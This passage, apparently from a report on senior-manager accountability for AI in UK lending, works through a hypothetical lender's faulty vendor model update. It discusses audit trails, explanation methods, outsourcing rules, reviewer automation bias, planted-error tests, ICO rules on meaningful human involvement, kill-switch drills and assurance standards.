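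"Reader 4" was a product name for several components that could change separately. In June 2026, members of the AI Consortium, an industry group that the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair, noted that most uses of generative AI combine several connected models and components, and that one can change without the others (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They wanted firms to test the whole system as well as its parts. At Tarnbrook, each application record therefore needs separate version entries for the language model, the prompt and the scorer.

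Keeping every record raises privacy concerns, since bank statements reveal a great deal about a person's life. Firms in the regulators' 2026 survey named data protection as their largest regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Tarnbrook had a legitimate reason to delete statements quickly, but it chose a retention period shorter than the time customers have to complain. It could have kept the statements of refused applicants for longer, with tighter limits on who could open them.

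Tarnbrook's system records are best at the beginning and thin out afterwards, which seems to be common. Lewis Silkin reports that 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies and that most approved and reviewed systems before launch, but that ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. The sample is small, and Legal 500 points out that the detailed findings, which come from 105 full responses, describe only the firms that took part. But the FCA has observed a similar pattern. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) mentions firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

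Monitoring the monthly refusal rate could hardly have caught this fault. Suppose "new job" cases rose from 100 a month to 200 after the update, and the scorer turned down half of the extra hundred for that reason. Those 50 refusals among 5,000 people would have raised the rate by one percentage point, which anyone reading the March report would have taken for ordinary variation. By the end of August, about 300 people would have been in Mr Pryce's position. A count of refusals by main reason would have shown the "new job" figure doubling.

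A related failure is that the incident register was empty, because Tarnbrook's staff thought of an incident as an outage and the system never went down. According to The Paypers, the FCA has said that firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. When two customers made the same complaint in the same month, someone should have looked for other cases.

### The senior manager's own trail

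If Tarnbrook had kept a complete technical log of every statement, version and score, an investigator could reconstruct each refusal and date the jump in "new job" cases to the hour, but could not tell from the log whether the head of lending knew about it. The system creates entries when it processes applications, and she takes no part in that. She learns about problems through reports, meetings and conversations, which leave a trace only if somebody writes them down. Even a record that she opened a dashboard on 3 April would not show what she understood from it.

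The FCA's October examples address this layer. Mondaq reports that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. At Tarnbrook, the operations manager oversaw the model daily and the head of lending was accountable for it, but the analyst's email never passed between them.

A good record of her involvement would have needed only four or five emails. She would have received the analyst's figures on 25 March and asked whether the new jobs were real. On 27 March the operations manager would have reported that staff had telephoned 30 applicants and 11 had not changed jobs. The same day she would have told reviewers to ask for a payslip before refusing anyone on that ground, and on 10 April she would have asked for the figures again. These emails would show that she received the information, questioned it, made a decision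 and followed up, even if the technical log were as poor as Tarnbrook's.

The dates of records matter because the legal test is what a competent manager would have done at the time. An email from March shows what the manager knew then. If she writes a memorandum in September, after the complaint, it is only her recollection, and an investigator will take into account that she now has a reason to remember events favourably.

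Managers may object that such records can be used against them. An email proves that a warning arrived, and a manager who did nothing about it is worse off than if she had never received it. But regulators also consider what she should have known, so deliberately avoiding bad news is a poor defence. Another worry is that managers will write questions purely for the file. Follow-up helps to distinguish these from real questions, because a question asked for show seldom leads to 30 telephone calls or a change in the rules for reviewers.

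The records also have to show that the named manager could have intervened. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, defines meaningful human control as the ability to exercise real understanding, authority and intervention, so that people can monitor, challenge and override what AI produces. A manager whose system has never gone wrong will have no real intervention on record. She can create the evidence by running a drill in which she switches the system off one morning, has staff process applications by hand, and notes how long it took and what went wrong.

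### What an explanation can prove

An investigator would probably start with the reasons in Mr Pryce's file, because they look like an account of the decision. Mills separates two qualities that such an account might have. Explainability is how far people can understand technically how a system works. Intelligibility is how far a person can make sense of what the system did, what that means for them and what they can do about it. Three kinds of explanation are in common use, and they differ considerably in what they prove.

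Feature-attribution methods divide a model's score among its inputs. The best-known, SHAP, uses a calculation from game theory. In its simplest form, it starts with a reference applicant and changes the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values. It does this in every possible order and averages the change in the score that each input causes.

| Time in job | Card use | Score |
|---|---|---|
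| Typical | Typical | 640 |
| As recorded for Mr Pryce | Typical | 580 |
| Typical | Mr Pryce's | 610 |
| As recorded for Mr Pryce | Mr Pryce's | 540 |

If time in job changes first, it lowers his score by 60 points, and card use then lowers it by 40. If card use changes first, his score falls by 30 points, and time in job then lowers it by 70. The averages are 65 points for time in job and 35 for card use, which add up to the 100-point gap between him and the typical applicant.

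These figures would show that time in job lowered his score most and that "irregular income" did not affect it. They would not show that the recorded time in job was false, or whether a new job is a good reason to refuse anyone. They also depend on the reference used for comparison. If the reference were an applicant who really had just changed jobs, time in job would contribute nothing and card use would account for the whole reduction in his score. A firm that stores attribution figures should therefore store the reference with them.

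A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the result. With a typical time in his job, Mr Pryce would have scored 610 and got his loan. With typical card use alone, he would have scored 580 and still been refused. Anyone who still has the exact model can easily check this by running it again. But most refusals have several possible counterfactuals, and the firm chooses which to report. It could truthfully tell an applicant that he would have been accepted with a much lower card balance and a smaller loan, and leave out the more awkward fact about his job.

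The language model's stated reasons are the weakest evidence of the three. Tarnbrook's language model receives the figures and the score but not the scorer's calculation, so it writes a plausible explanation of the result. Even when one language model both recommends and explains, its explanation is also generated text and need not match what produced the recommendation. A firm can test a stated reason by removing that fact from the application and rerunning the application several times. If the recommendation stays the same, the fact was not decisive. Tarnbrook should still keep the drafted text, because it shows what the reviewer read.

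A separate question is whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note that the FCA published, tested this on 8,860 UK adults in an online experiment. Each participant judged five invented credit applications and earned money for correct answers. The researchers had built a simple algorithm from real credit files to predict missed payments. It decided two of the five cases correctly and wrongly refused the other three. Participants saw one of four explanations, assigned at random:

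- all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants;
- only the inputs the algorithm used, with their importance and direction;
- a combination of the two;
- the combination plus the exact decision rule.

People who saw only the data did best, judging 82% of cases correctly. The other groups, in the order listed, scored 3, 4 and 7 percentage points lower. The effect of fuller explanations depended on the kind of error. When the algorithm had used a debt-collection record that did not belong to the applicant, 92% of the data-only group challenged the refusal, and two of the fuller explanations raised this by about 2 points. When the algorithm refused someone because it had ignored an income of £280,000, only 51% of the data-only group objected, and the fuller explanations lowered this by 11 to 20 points. The exact rule lowered it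 most. The researchers suggest that the rule may have led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it instead of whether it made sense, or that there was more to read.

Participants who saw more of the algorithm's workings were also 4 to 6 points more confident that they could challenge a bad decision, although they were worse at doing so. A firm would therefore learn little about whether its explanations worked by asking customers if they were helpful. The experiment is a limited guide to Tarnbrook because the algorithm was far simpler than a modern scoring system, and the participants were members of the public, so it does not predict how lending staff would perform.

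The experiment does suggest an inexpensive remedy for Mr Pryce's case. Tarnbrook refused him because of false data, the kind of error that nearly everyone in the experiment spotted when they could compare the record with the facts. If the refusal letter had listed the figures Tarnbrook used, including "1 month in job", he could have corrected them in March. Applicants are much less likely to notice flaws in the scoring logic, so the firm has to look for those itself.

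The FCA took a similar view in its October examples. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain complex systems in technical detail. It criticised firms that gave consumers technical explanations they could not follow, or that concentrated on how a model works without demonstrating good outcomes. Firms had already made much the same point to the Bank of England, whose *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records several participants saying that validating a model by understanding how it maps inputs to outputs was no longer tenable for the more complex systems. They wanted more weight on testing and monitoring results. At Tarnbrook, 30 telephone calls would have been better evidence than any of the three kinds of explanation.

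### Why a buyer sees less than a builder

Tarnbrook did not know about the 2 March change, and its supplier may not have known either, because the AI developer made it. According to the AI Consortium's minutes, members said in February 2026 that firms may have limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice, and limited visibility of a model's design, performance changes and update schedule.

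Lewis Silkin reports that firms in the 2026 survey relied on deep technical understanding for 77% of the systems they built themselves but only 24% of those they bought. For the other bought systems, they mostly relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms. Bought systems made up 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, so the systems firms consider most important are often ones they understand less well.

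Under *SYSC 8 Outsourcing*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, a firm like Tarnbrook that outsources a critical or important function "remains fully responsible for discharging all of its obligations under the regulatory system". The arrangement must not result in senior people delegating their responsibility. A function is critical or important if a failure in it would materially impair the firm's compliance, its finances or the continuity of its services. Reading and scoring every loan application would almost certainly qualify.

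The same chapter lists conditions that would help a head of lending to meet that responsibility. The supplier must disclose any development that may materially affect its ability to do the work properly, and may subcontract only with the firm's written consent. The firm must keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier. The firm, its auditors and the FCA must have access to relevant data and premises. These conditions are rules for "common platform" firms (broadly banks, building societies and investment firms), but for Tarnbrook they are guidance that it should take into account. A binding rule still makes Tarnbrook fully responsible, but whether it gets these conditions depends more on what it can negotiate.

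The disclosure condition also has a gap. A developer that releases a better language model will not think it has made anyone's system worse at reading bank statements, and for most statements it may be right. Mondaq reports that the FCA suggests firms strengthen their contracts to get notice of model updates. But Tarnbrook's contract is with the supplier, so a notice clause works only if the supplier has a similar one with the developer.

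Tarnbrook can partly protect itself by running a fixed set of, say, 500 past applications through the system every night. If the readings shift by more than their usual variation and nobody has announced a change, Tarnbrook will know that something has changed. This check would have raised an alarm on 3 March, provided the set included a few people whose pay had arrived under a new name, though Tarnbrook would still not have known what the developer did.

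Training data is harder to obtain. SYSC 8 refers to "data related to the outsourced activities", and a supplier could argue that this covers Tarnbrook's applications but not the data a developer used to train a general-purpose model. The supplier may never have had that data. Tarnbrook therefore cannot inspect the training data and can only test how the model behaves on people like its own customers.

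The PRA's supervisory statement on outsourcing, *SS2/21* (2021), gives banks and insurers fuller guidance and also applies beyond outsourcing. Slaughter and May (2021) explain that the PRA wants adequate control over every outside dependency that might affect the PRA's objectives. The security vendor UpGuard lists off-the-shelf machine-learning models among the statement's examples of arrangements that are not outsourcing. A bank that buys a model and runs it on its own computers is therefore still subject to the PRA's expectations, even if it has outsourced nothing.

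Under *Access, audit, and information rights*, the audit chapter of the PRA's statement, a firm may rely on certificates, on independent reports that the supplier provides, or on its own inspections, alone or in a "pooled audit" with other customers. For important arrangements, it must not assume that the existence of a certificate is sufficient evidence. The PRA expects an independent report to be up to date, to cover the systems and controls that the firm has identified as key, and to include tests of whether those controls work. Whoever reads it at the firm needs relevant expertise. After a pooled audit, each firm has to work out what the shared findings mean for its own business.

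Suppose Tarnbrook's supplier had sent an independent report on its information security, dated November 2025. The report might be accurate and thorough but irrelevant to Mr Pryce's refusal, because it covered a different risk and predated the change. Tarnbrook's file should record who read the report, what that person concluded it did not cover, and what Tarnbrook did about those gaps.

The PRA has published a new version of SS2/21 that takes effect on 18 March 2027, and a new version of SYSC 8 is due on the same day. Regulators have also begun to supervise some suppliers directly. According to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle were designated "critical third parties" on 10 July 2026. The plan also proposes a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would examine AI suppliers once on behalf of many firms.

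### Accountability without control

The firms and other organisations that responded to the Mills Review raised this mismatch themselves. The review's annex, which summarises 140 responses, reports that firms expect to remain responsible for outcomes, but many have limited visibility of, or control over, the models further up the chain. Respondents also counted poor traceability within AI decisions among the main risks. The annex does not say how many firms took each view, and firms have an interest in stressing how little they control, but the survey figures on bought systems support their account.

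TheCityUK, an industry body, told the review that its members wanted clarity on how the Senior Managers Regime applies where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. Some members favoured illustrative scenarios from the FCA, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a real problem.

The existing test already helps a manager in this position because it concerns the steps open to her, not those open to the AI developer. Suppose the head of lending had asked the supplier in February for notice of every change to the language model, and the supplier had refused. She could then have set up the nightly test, required a payslip before any loan refusal that depended on a new job, or kept the £5,000 limit until she had seen a year of results. If she had recorded the request, the supplier's refusal and her response, the supplier's secrecy would have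 become part of her evidence. Without those records, an investigator could not tell whether she had accepted the supplier's terms after weighing the risk or had never read them.

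## Does a human reviewer prove that a human was in control?

A firm that must show that people control its AI will usually point first to someone who approved the output. Tarnbrook can do this for Mr Pryce, because a member of staff confirmed his refusal and the file holds a staff number and a time. This record proves that somebody had a chance to object, but it is evidence of control only if reviewers in that position usually notice and correct wrong answers. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or rely too readily on the AI. The reviewer who spent 38 seconds on Mr Pryce, without seeing his bank statement, may have had all three problems.

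### What reviewers do with an algorithm's advice

The experiment closest to Tarnbrook's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to lend to or hire. The bankers earned more if the person they picked had repaid more.

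About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and the generic AI led its users to discriminate against both women and Italians.

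However, participants often went against the AI's grades. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this tendency to discount a machine's advice algorithm aversion. In follow-up interviews, participants said they wanted better guidance on when to override the AI.

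In the experiment, a log of who approved what would have looked the same whichever AI the participants used. The experiment does not show how often reviewers catch errors, though, because participants were choosing between strangers in a game and had no documents to check.

The opposite failing is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many approval screens create this difference in effort. If a Tarnbrook reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a justification to overturn it, the design encourages them to confirm.

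Estimates of how common automation bias is vary widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found it in its purest form in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Of the studies collected in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent for experts working in their own field.

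That is reassuring for lenders, whose reviewers are experienced staff, but even experts may not improve on the AI's performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which doctors worked with language models. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone. In another experiment, clinicians became less accurate when they were given systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

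Studies of court decisions have produced similar results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

Overrides can also do harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders whose software flags uncertain predictions and passes them to a person. In the most troubling case, the model favours granting the loan and the lender refuses it. If lenders do this more often to members of one group, that group fares worse than it would have with the model alone. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argue from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable when a credit case is ambiguous. Both points can be true, because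 a reviewer may know what an odd payslip means and still be harsher on some applicants than on others. A firm therefore needs to check the overrides as well as the approvals.

### Testing Tarnbrook's reviewers with planted errors

None of these studies shows how good Tarnbrook's own reviewers are, but Tarnbrook can find out. Suppose 1,000 refusals have passed through its reviewers, and experienced underwriters use the original documents to reassess a random sample of them. If the underwriters conclude that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, Tarnbrook should have accepted about 50 of the 1,000 applicants.

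The reviewers overturned 10 of the 1,000 refusals, so they caught at most 10 of the 50 errors. If four of those overrides reversed correct refusals, the reviewers caught six.

They also agreed with the AI 99% of the time. In its guidance, ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, suggests recording how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and why, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree. This is cheap and worth doing, but an agreement rate means little without the AI's error rate. A perfect reviewer of this AI would agree 95% of the time, but would agree 99% of the time if the AI were wrong in only one case out of 100.

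Tarnbrook can measure the catch rate directly. It takes 100 old applications whose right answers it knows, gives each a wrong AI recommendation, and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary queue over several weeks. Staff know the firm runs such tests but not which cases are planted, and the software blocks any letter to a customer about those cases.

The reviewers catch 40 of the 100 planted errors, a measured rate of 40%, but a sample of 100 leaves some doubt about the true rate. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 31% to 50%. If Tarnbrook had planted only 20 errors and its reviewers had caught eight, the interval would have run from about 22% to 61%, which is too wide to be of much use.

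If the reviewers do as well in ordinary work, they catch 20 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions and miss 30, or between 25 and 35 given the interval. Tarnbrook refuses about 1,500 people a month, so staff would confirm about 45 wrong refusals a month.

These results do not fit the live record, though. At a 40% catch rate, reviewers would have overturned about 20 refusals in the 1,000, but they overturned 10. They may have been more alert during the test, or the planted errors may have been easier to spot than the real ones. Tarnbrook can investigate the second possibility by sorting the errors into types.

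| Type of error | Planted | Caught in the test | Share of the 50 real errors | Catches to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's explanation contradicts the figures on the screen | 60 | 36 (60%) | 10 | 6 |
| The figures on the screen misstate the bank statement | 40 | 4 (10%) | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

On these numbers the real catch rate is 20%, and 40 errors get through in every 1,000 decisions. Most of the real errors are like Mr Pryce's, where the language model misread a document that the reviewer never saw. Reviewers miss these errors because Tarnbrook has asked them to check the AI's work without giving them the means to do it, not because they are careless. A planted-error test therefore has to copy the kinds of errors the system makes, in roughly the proportions it makes them. It also has to count sound refusals that reviewers overturn, since a reviewer who overturned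 everything would otherwise score 100%.

All 1,000 refusals are signed, including the 40 or so that are wrong. Unlike the signatures, which only record who was on duty, the test shows how much difference the reviewer made and where the checks fail. The head of lending could act on the results, for example by putting the bank statement on the reviewer's screen and running the test again.

She could also change the order of work. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before they see it. Explanations of the AI's answer can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A Tarnbrook reviewer might first read the statement and enter the length of employment herself, and only then see the AI's figure and the score.

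Staff must also be free to act on what they notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong, and making sure that productivity targets don't harm the careers of staff who override the AI. If Tarnbrook pays reviewers by the number of cases they close, a better screen will help only a little.

### What data-protection law counts as human involvement

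UK data-protection law has its own test of whether a person really took part in a decision. Under Article 22A of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), still formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated when nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the article, which applies to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. It took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply retrospectively, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Tarnbrook refused Mr Pryce about a month after it took effect.

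The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the automatic refusal of an online credit application is a significant decision. For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
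- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The review must come before the firm applies the decision, and the firm should record how the reviewer took part. The firm must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, since a reviewer may find a profile hard to explain or challenge.

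Tarnbrook's reviewers met some of these criteria. They looked at each refusal before it went out and could overturn it, but they saw only a score and a short explanation, not the data behind them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a similar case study from recruitment, in which a hiring manager reads the "green" candidates closely but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. Most of the employers it spoke to when it examined recruitment had thought their tools merely supported decisions.

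Mr Pryce's refusal was therefore probably a solely automated decision, which is not unlawful in itself. Erskine-Fox describes the 2025 Act as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Tarnbrook would have had to tell Mr Pryce about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A firm that believes its staff take the decisions may have none of these safeguards.

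Bank statements can reveal health problems or religious beliefs, and the UK GDPR restricts solely automated decisions based even partly on these kinds of "special category" data. To make such a decision, a firm generally needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal need combined with a substantial public interest.

EU law is stricter about automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The law firm thinks the process might not have been legal in the UK either.

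The ICO's test is not yet final. Its consultation closed on 29 May, and a statutory code of practice is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising from 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

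Passing this test does not show that a firm's senior managers are in control. The ICO's criteria mostly concern the reviewer's opportunity and competence, and they set no minimum rate for catching errors. A trained underwriter with full authority and all the data could meet every criterion and still miss most errors. The test also concerns one decision about one person, while the Senior Managers Regime covers how a manager ran a whole area. Tarnbrook could lawfully automate every refusal, with the four safeguards, and its head of lending could still be in control through limits and monitoring. If the head of lending never asked what reviewers were finding, careful review of every case would not put that manager in control.

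### How the regime fares as AI does more

Mills describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. The table applies them to Tarnbrook's lending and gives the review's finding on the Senior Managers Regime for each role.

| Human role | What it would look like at Tarnbrook | Finding on the Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An underwriter asks the AI to summarise a bank statement, then decides | Works effectively; a person directly oversees the task |
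| Collaborator | The underwriter and the AI work through the application together | Works effectively; accountability stays clear |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a refusal and the underwriter decides | Works effectively, but may need people to challenge the AI's output effectively |
| Approver | The AI prepares the refusal and the letter, and a reviewer authorises them | Accountability is clear, but oversight becomes harder |
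| Observer | The AI decides every application within set limits, and staff watch the results | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise; meaningful human control is likely to be "difficult to evidence" |

The review does not predict that every use of AI will reach the last row, and it expects firms to automate routine, reversible work first. Its findings are based on consultation responses and its own analysis, not on tests of how well people perform in each role.

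The experiments weaken the more reassuring findings, because the consultant role works only if people challenge the AI effectively. At Tarnbrook the AI recommends and a person decides, so its reviewers are formally consultants. But a reviewer who overturns one refusal in 100 after a brief look at a score is in practice a weak approver. Two firms could describe their processes the same way and have very different degrees of control, which a planted-error test would reveal.

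An approver can become an observer in the same way. If the queue grows until reviewers authorise refusals in batches, nobody decides individual cases, though the organisation chart still lists an approver. Mills accepts that a firm cannot rely on the mere presence of a human reviewer. It has to define that reviewer's task, the information on which they work and the points at which they can step in, and it needs a way to record challenges and escalate problems.

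### When nobody reviews each case

Even a careful reviewer cannot detect some problems by looking at one case at a time. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US lending platform and found that the platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. An underwriter looking at one woman's application could not have seen this, and whether she later repaid or defaulted would not show that her estimated risk was too high. The pattern appears only when predictions are compared with results across thousands of loans.

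So control at the observer stage differs in kind from case-by-case review. The manager sets the conditions in which the AI works, arranges to hear when something goes wrong, and keeps the power to stop it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives a bank-loan example in which a person controls when and how the bank uses the AI and can pause it if systemic bias appears.

If Tarnbrook dropped its reviewers and let the AI decide every application, the head of lending would start by setting limits. The AI may lend up to £5,000, may not refuse anyone because of a new job without first asking for a payslip, and must send an application to staff when it cannot read a document. Software outside the AI should enforce these limits, because a language model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

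The ICO has similar expectations of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), lawyers report that it wants an agent's level of autonomy to be a deliberate choice, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner. For Tarnbrook, that would probably be the operations manager, with the head of lending accountable for the area.

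An alarm has to track the right number over the right period. Before the fault that led to Mr Pryce's refusal, the system recorded about 100 applicants a month as having new jobs, or 23 a week. Chance alone would move the weekly count up or down by about five, so an alarm set at 38 would ring falsely less than once in five years. After the fault the count rose to about 46 a week, which would have given the alarm about a 90% chance of ringing in the first full week. By then Tarnbrook would have wrongly refused about a dozen people, compared with the 300 or so it had refused by the end of August. A daily alarm set on the same principle would have been slower, because counts of three or four a day vary too much.

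An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. According to The Parliament Magazine, the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator formally had control but had no time to use it. Lending allows more time, but the same problem arises when an alert arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday in the inbox of someone on leave.

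The power to stop the system also depends on whether people are available to take over its work. Tarnbrook receives about 240 applications each working day. If a proper manual decision takes 15 minutes, replacing the AI would take 60 hours of work a day, or about eight people. A lender that has moved those people to other jobs can still switch the AI off, but only by closing to new customers. Managers facing that choice are likely to wait and hope that the alarm was false.

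For this reason Tarnbrook should test its ability to stop the AI, just as it tests its reviewers. Someone other than the operations manager feeds the system a batch of faulty cases without warning and times the response. The record includes when the alarm rang, who saw it, when the AI stopped, how many decisions it made in between and how staff coped afterwards. If the response takes four hours on a Tuesday morning but two days over a weekend, the head of lending learns that she has less control at weekends. If she then arranges weekend cover and repeats the drill, she has the kind of evidence that Mills expects to be hard to produce.

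Staff should still rework a random sample of cases each month to learn the AI's error rate, and customers need a person who can reconsider a decision. But checking results afterwards is not enough. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) reports that the ICO also expects organisations to understand an AI system's objectives, the personal data it can reach, the actions it may take and the stages at which people can intervene.

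### Can anyone be responsible for a decision nobody made?

Even a well-run observer does not make the decisions. Mills sees a possible gap here. The regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for an outcome, and the people formally responsible may be unable to exercise meaningful control. He cites in support *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci.

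We normally blame people for harm only if they could have foreseen it and done something about it. Nobody at the AI developer intended its new model to misread payroll names, and nobody at the supplier or Tarnbrook knew that it would. If they all behaved sensibly, it seems unfair to blame anyone for the wrong Mr Pryce suffered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for avoiding this outcome. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, and "tracing" requires that the behaviour can be followed back to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

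The usual reply is that accountability for a role has never required control over each decision. Before Tarnbrook bought its AI, the head of lending might have managed 20 underwriters without seeing most of their decisions or being able to predict their mistakes. She would have been accountable because she had accepted a job that gave her the power to hire them, set their limits, check their work and close a product. Mills likewise says that firms and individuals remain accountable for the outcomes of AI even where parts of a model's behaviour are outside their direct control.

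The comparison with staff is not exact. An underwriter who ignored the rules could explain her reasoning and be disciplined or dismissed. An AI system has no legal personality, as Mills notes, citing the Law Commission, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Some of the blame that used to fall on junior staff now has to fall on the manager or on no one. There is a risk that it falls on the nearest person, such as the reviewer who had 38 seconds and no bank statement.

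People want different things from responsibility. Mr Pryce wants a correction and perhaps compensation, and Tarnbrook owes him those whether or not any individual was at fault. The FCA wants someone who must explain how lending was run, and the head of lending has that duty because of her role. The reasonable-steps test already limits personal punishment to managers who fell short, so UK law accepts that an AI system may cause harm for which no individual deserves a penalty. Mills still sees a purpose in personal accountability, because firms rushing to adopt AI might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growth.

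Holding a manager accountable for a system makes sense only if she has real powers over it, such as setting limits, being told about problems and stopping it. But the head of lending can nearly always refuse to put the system into use until she has those powers. If she lets it run without them, that decision is her own, and a regulator can fairly ask her to justify it.

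## What would a formal assurance standard have to contain?

A head of lending who has set limits, installed an alarm and practised switching the AI off may want someone independent to confirm that these controls work. Mills suggests that assurance tools, including checks before and after launch, could help senior managers take reasonable steps, even where third parties run the models. But an expert can study an AI system for months without providing assurance in the auditor's sense, which also depends on who will rely on the report, exactly what the expert examined and which benchmarks they used.

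### What auditors mean by assurance

Auditors who examine something other than past financial statements work under an international standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised). National bodies publish their own editions, such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). An assurance engagement at Tarnbrook would need:

- a responsible party, in charge of the thing under examination (Tarnbrook, whose head of lending runs the process);
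- a practitioner, who examines it and reports (an audit firm or a specialist assessor);
- intended users, who rely on the report (the board and the FCA);
- a subject matter (for example, the controls around the lending AI during 2026);
- suitable criteria, which are the benchmarks for measuring it;
- evidence, enough of it and of good enough quality;
- a written conclusion.

The users must include someone other than the responsible party, so a report that only Tarnbrook's managers will read is advice rather than assurance. Tarnbrook would usually assess itself first and state, for instance, that its controls operated effectively all year. The practitioner would then test that statement. Tarnbrook still needs its own grounds for the statement and cannot use the practitioner's report in their place.

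Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and gives a positive opinion, such as that the controls operated effectively. Limited assurance leaves more risk, and the practitioner gives a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the firm's statement is materially wrong. The practitioner may ask staff more questions, test fewer items and use more aggregated figures than for reasonable assurance. A practitioner giving limited assurance could have seen Tarnbrook's refusal rate rise by one percentage point in March and truthfully reported that nothing had come to their attention.

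ISAE 3000 does not set a percentage for reasonable or limited assurance. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than a trivial gain in confidence to just short of reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise what the practitioner did. Users need more assurance when a wrong conclusion could do them more harm, which points to reasonable assurance for a system that refuses 1,500 people a month.

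A conclusion can also cover a single date or a period. Tarnbrook's controls might have passed on 1 March 2026, the day before the language model changed. A report on the year to December would have had to address the change and the six months in which nobody noticed it. A senior manager's duty extends to breaches that continue, so a standard for accountability would need to require conclusions that cover a period.

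### Why the criteria come first

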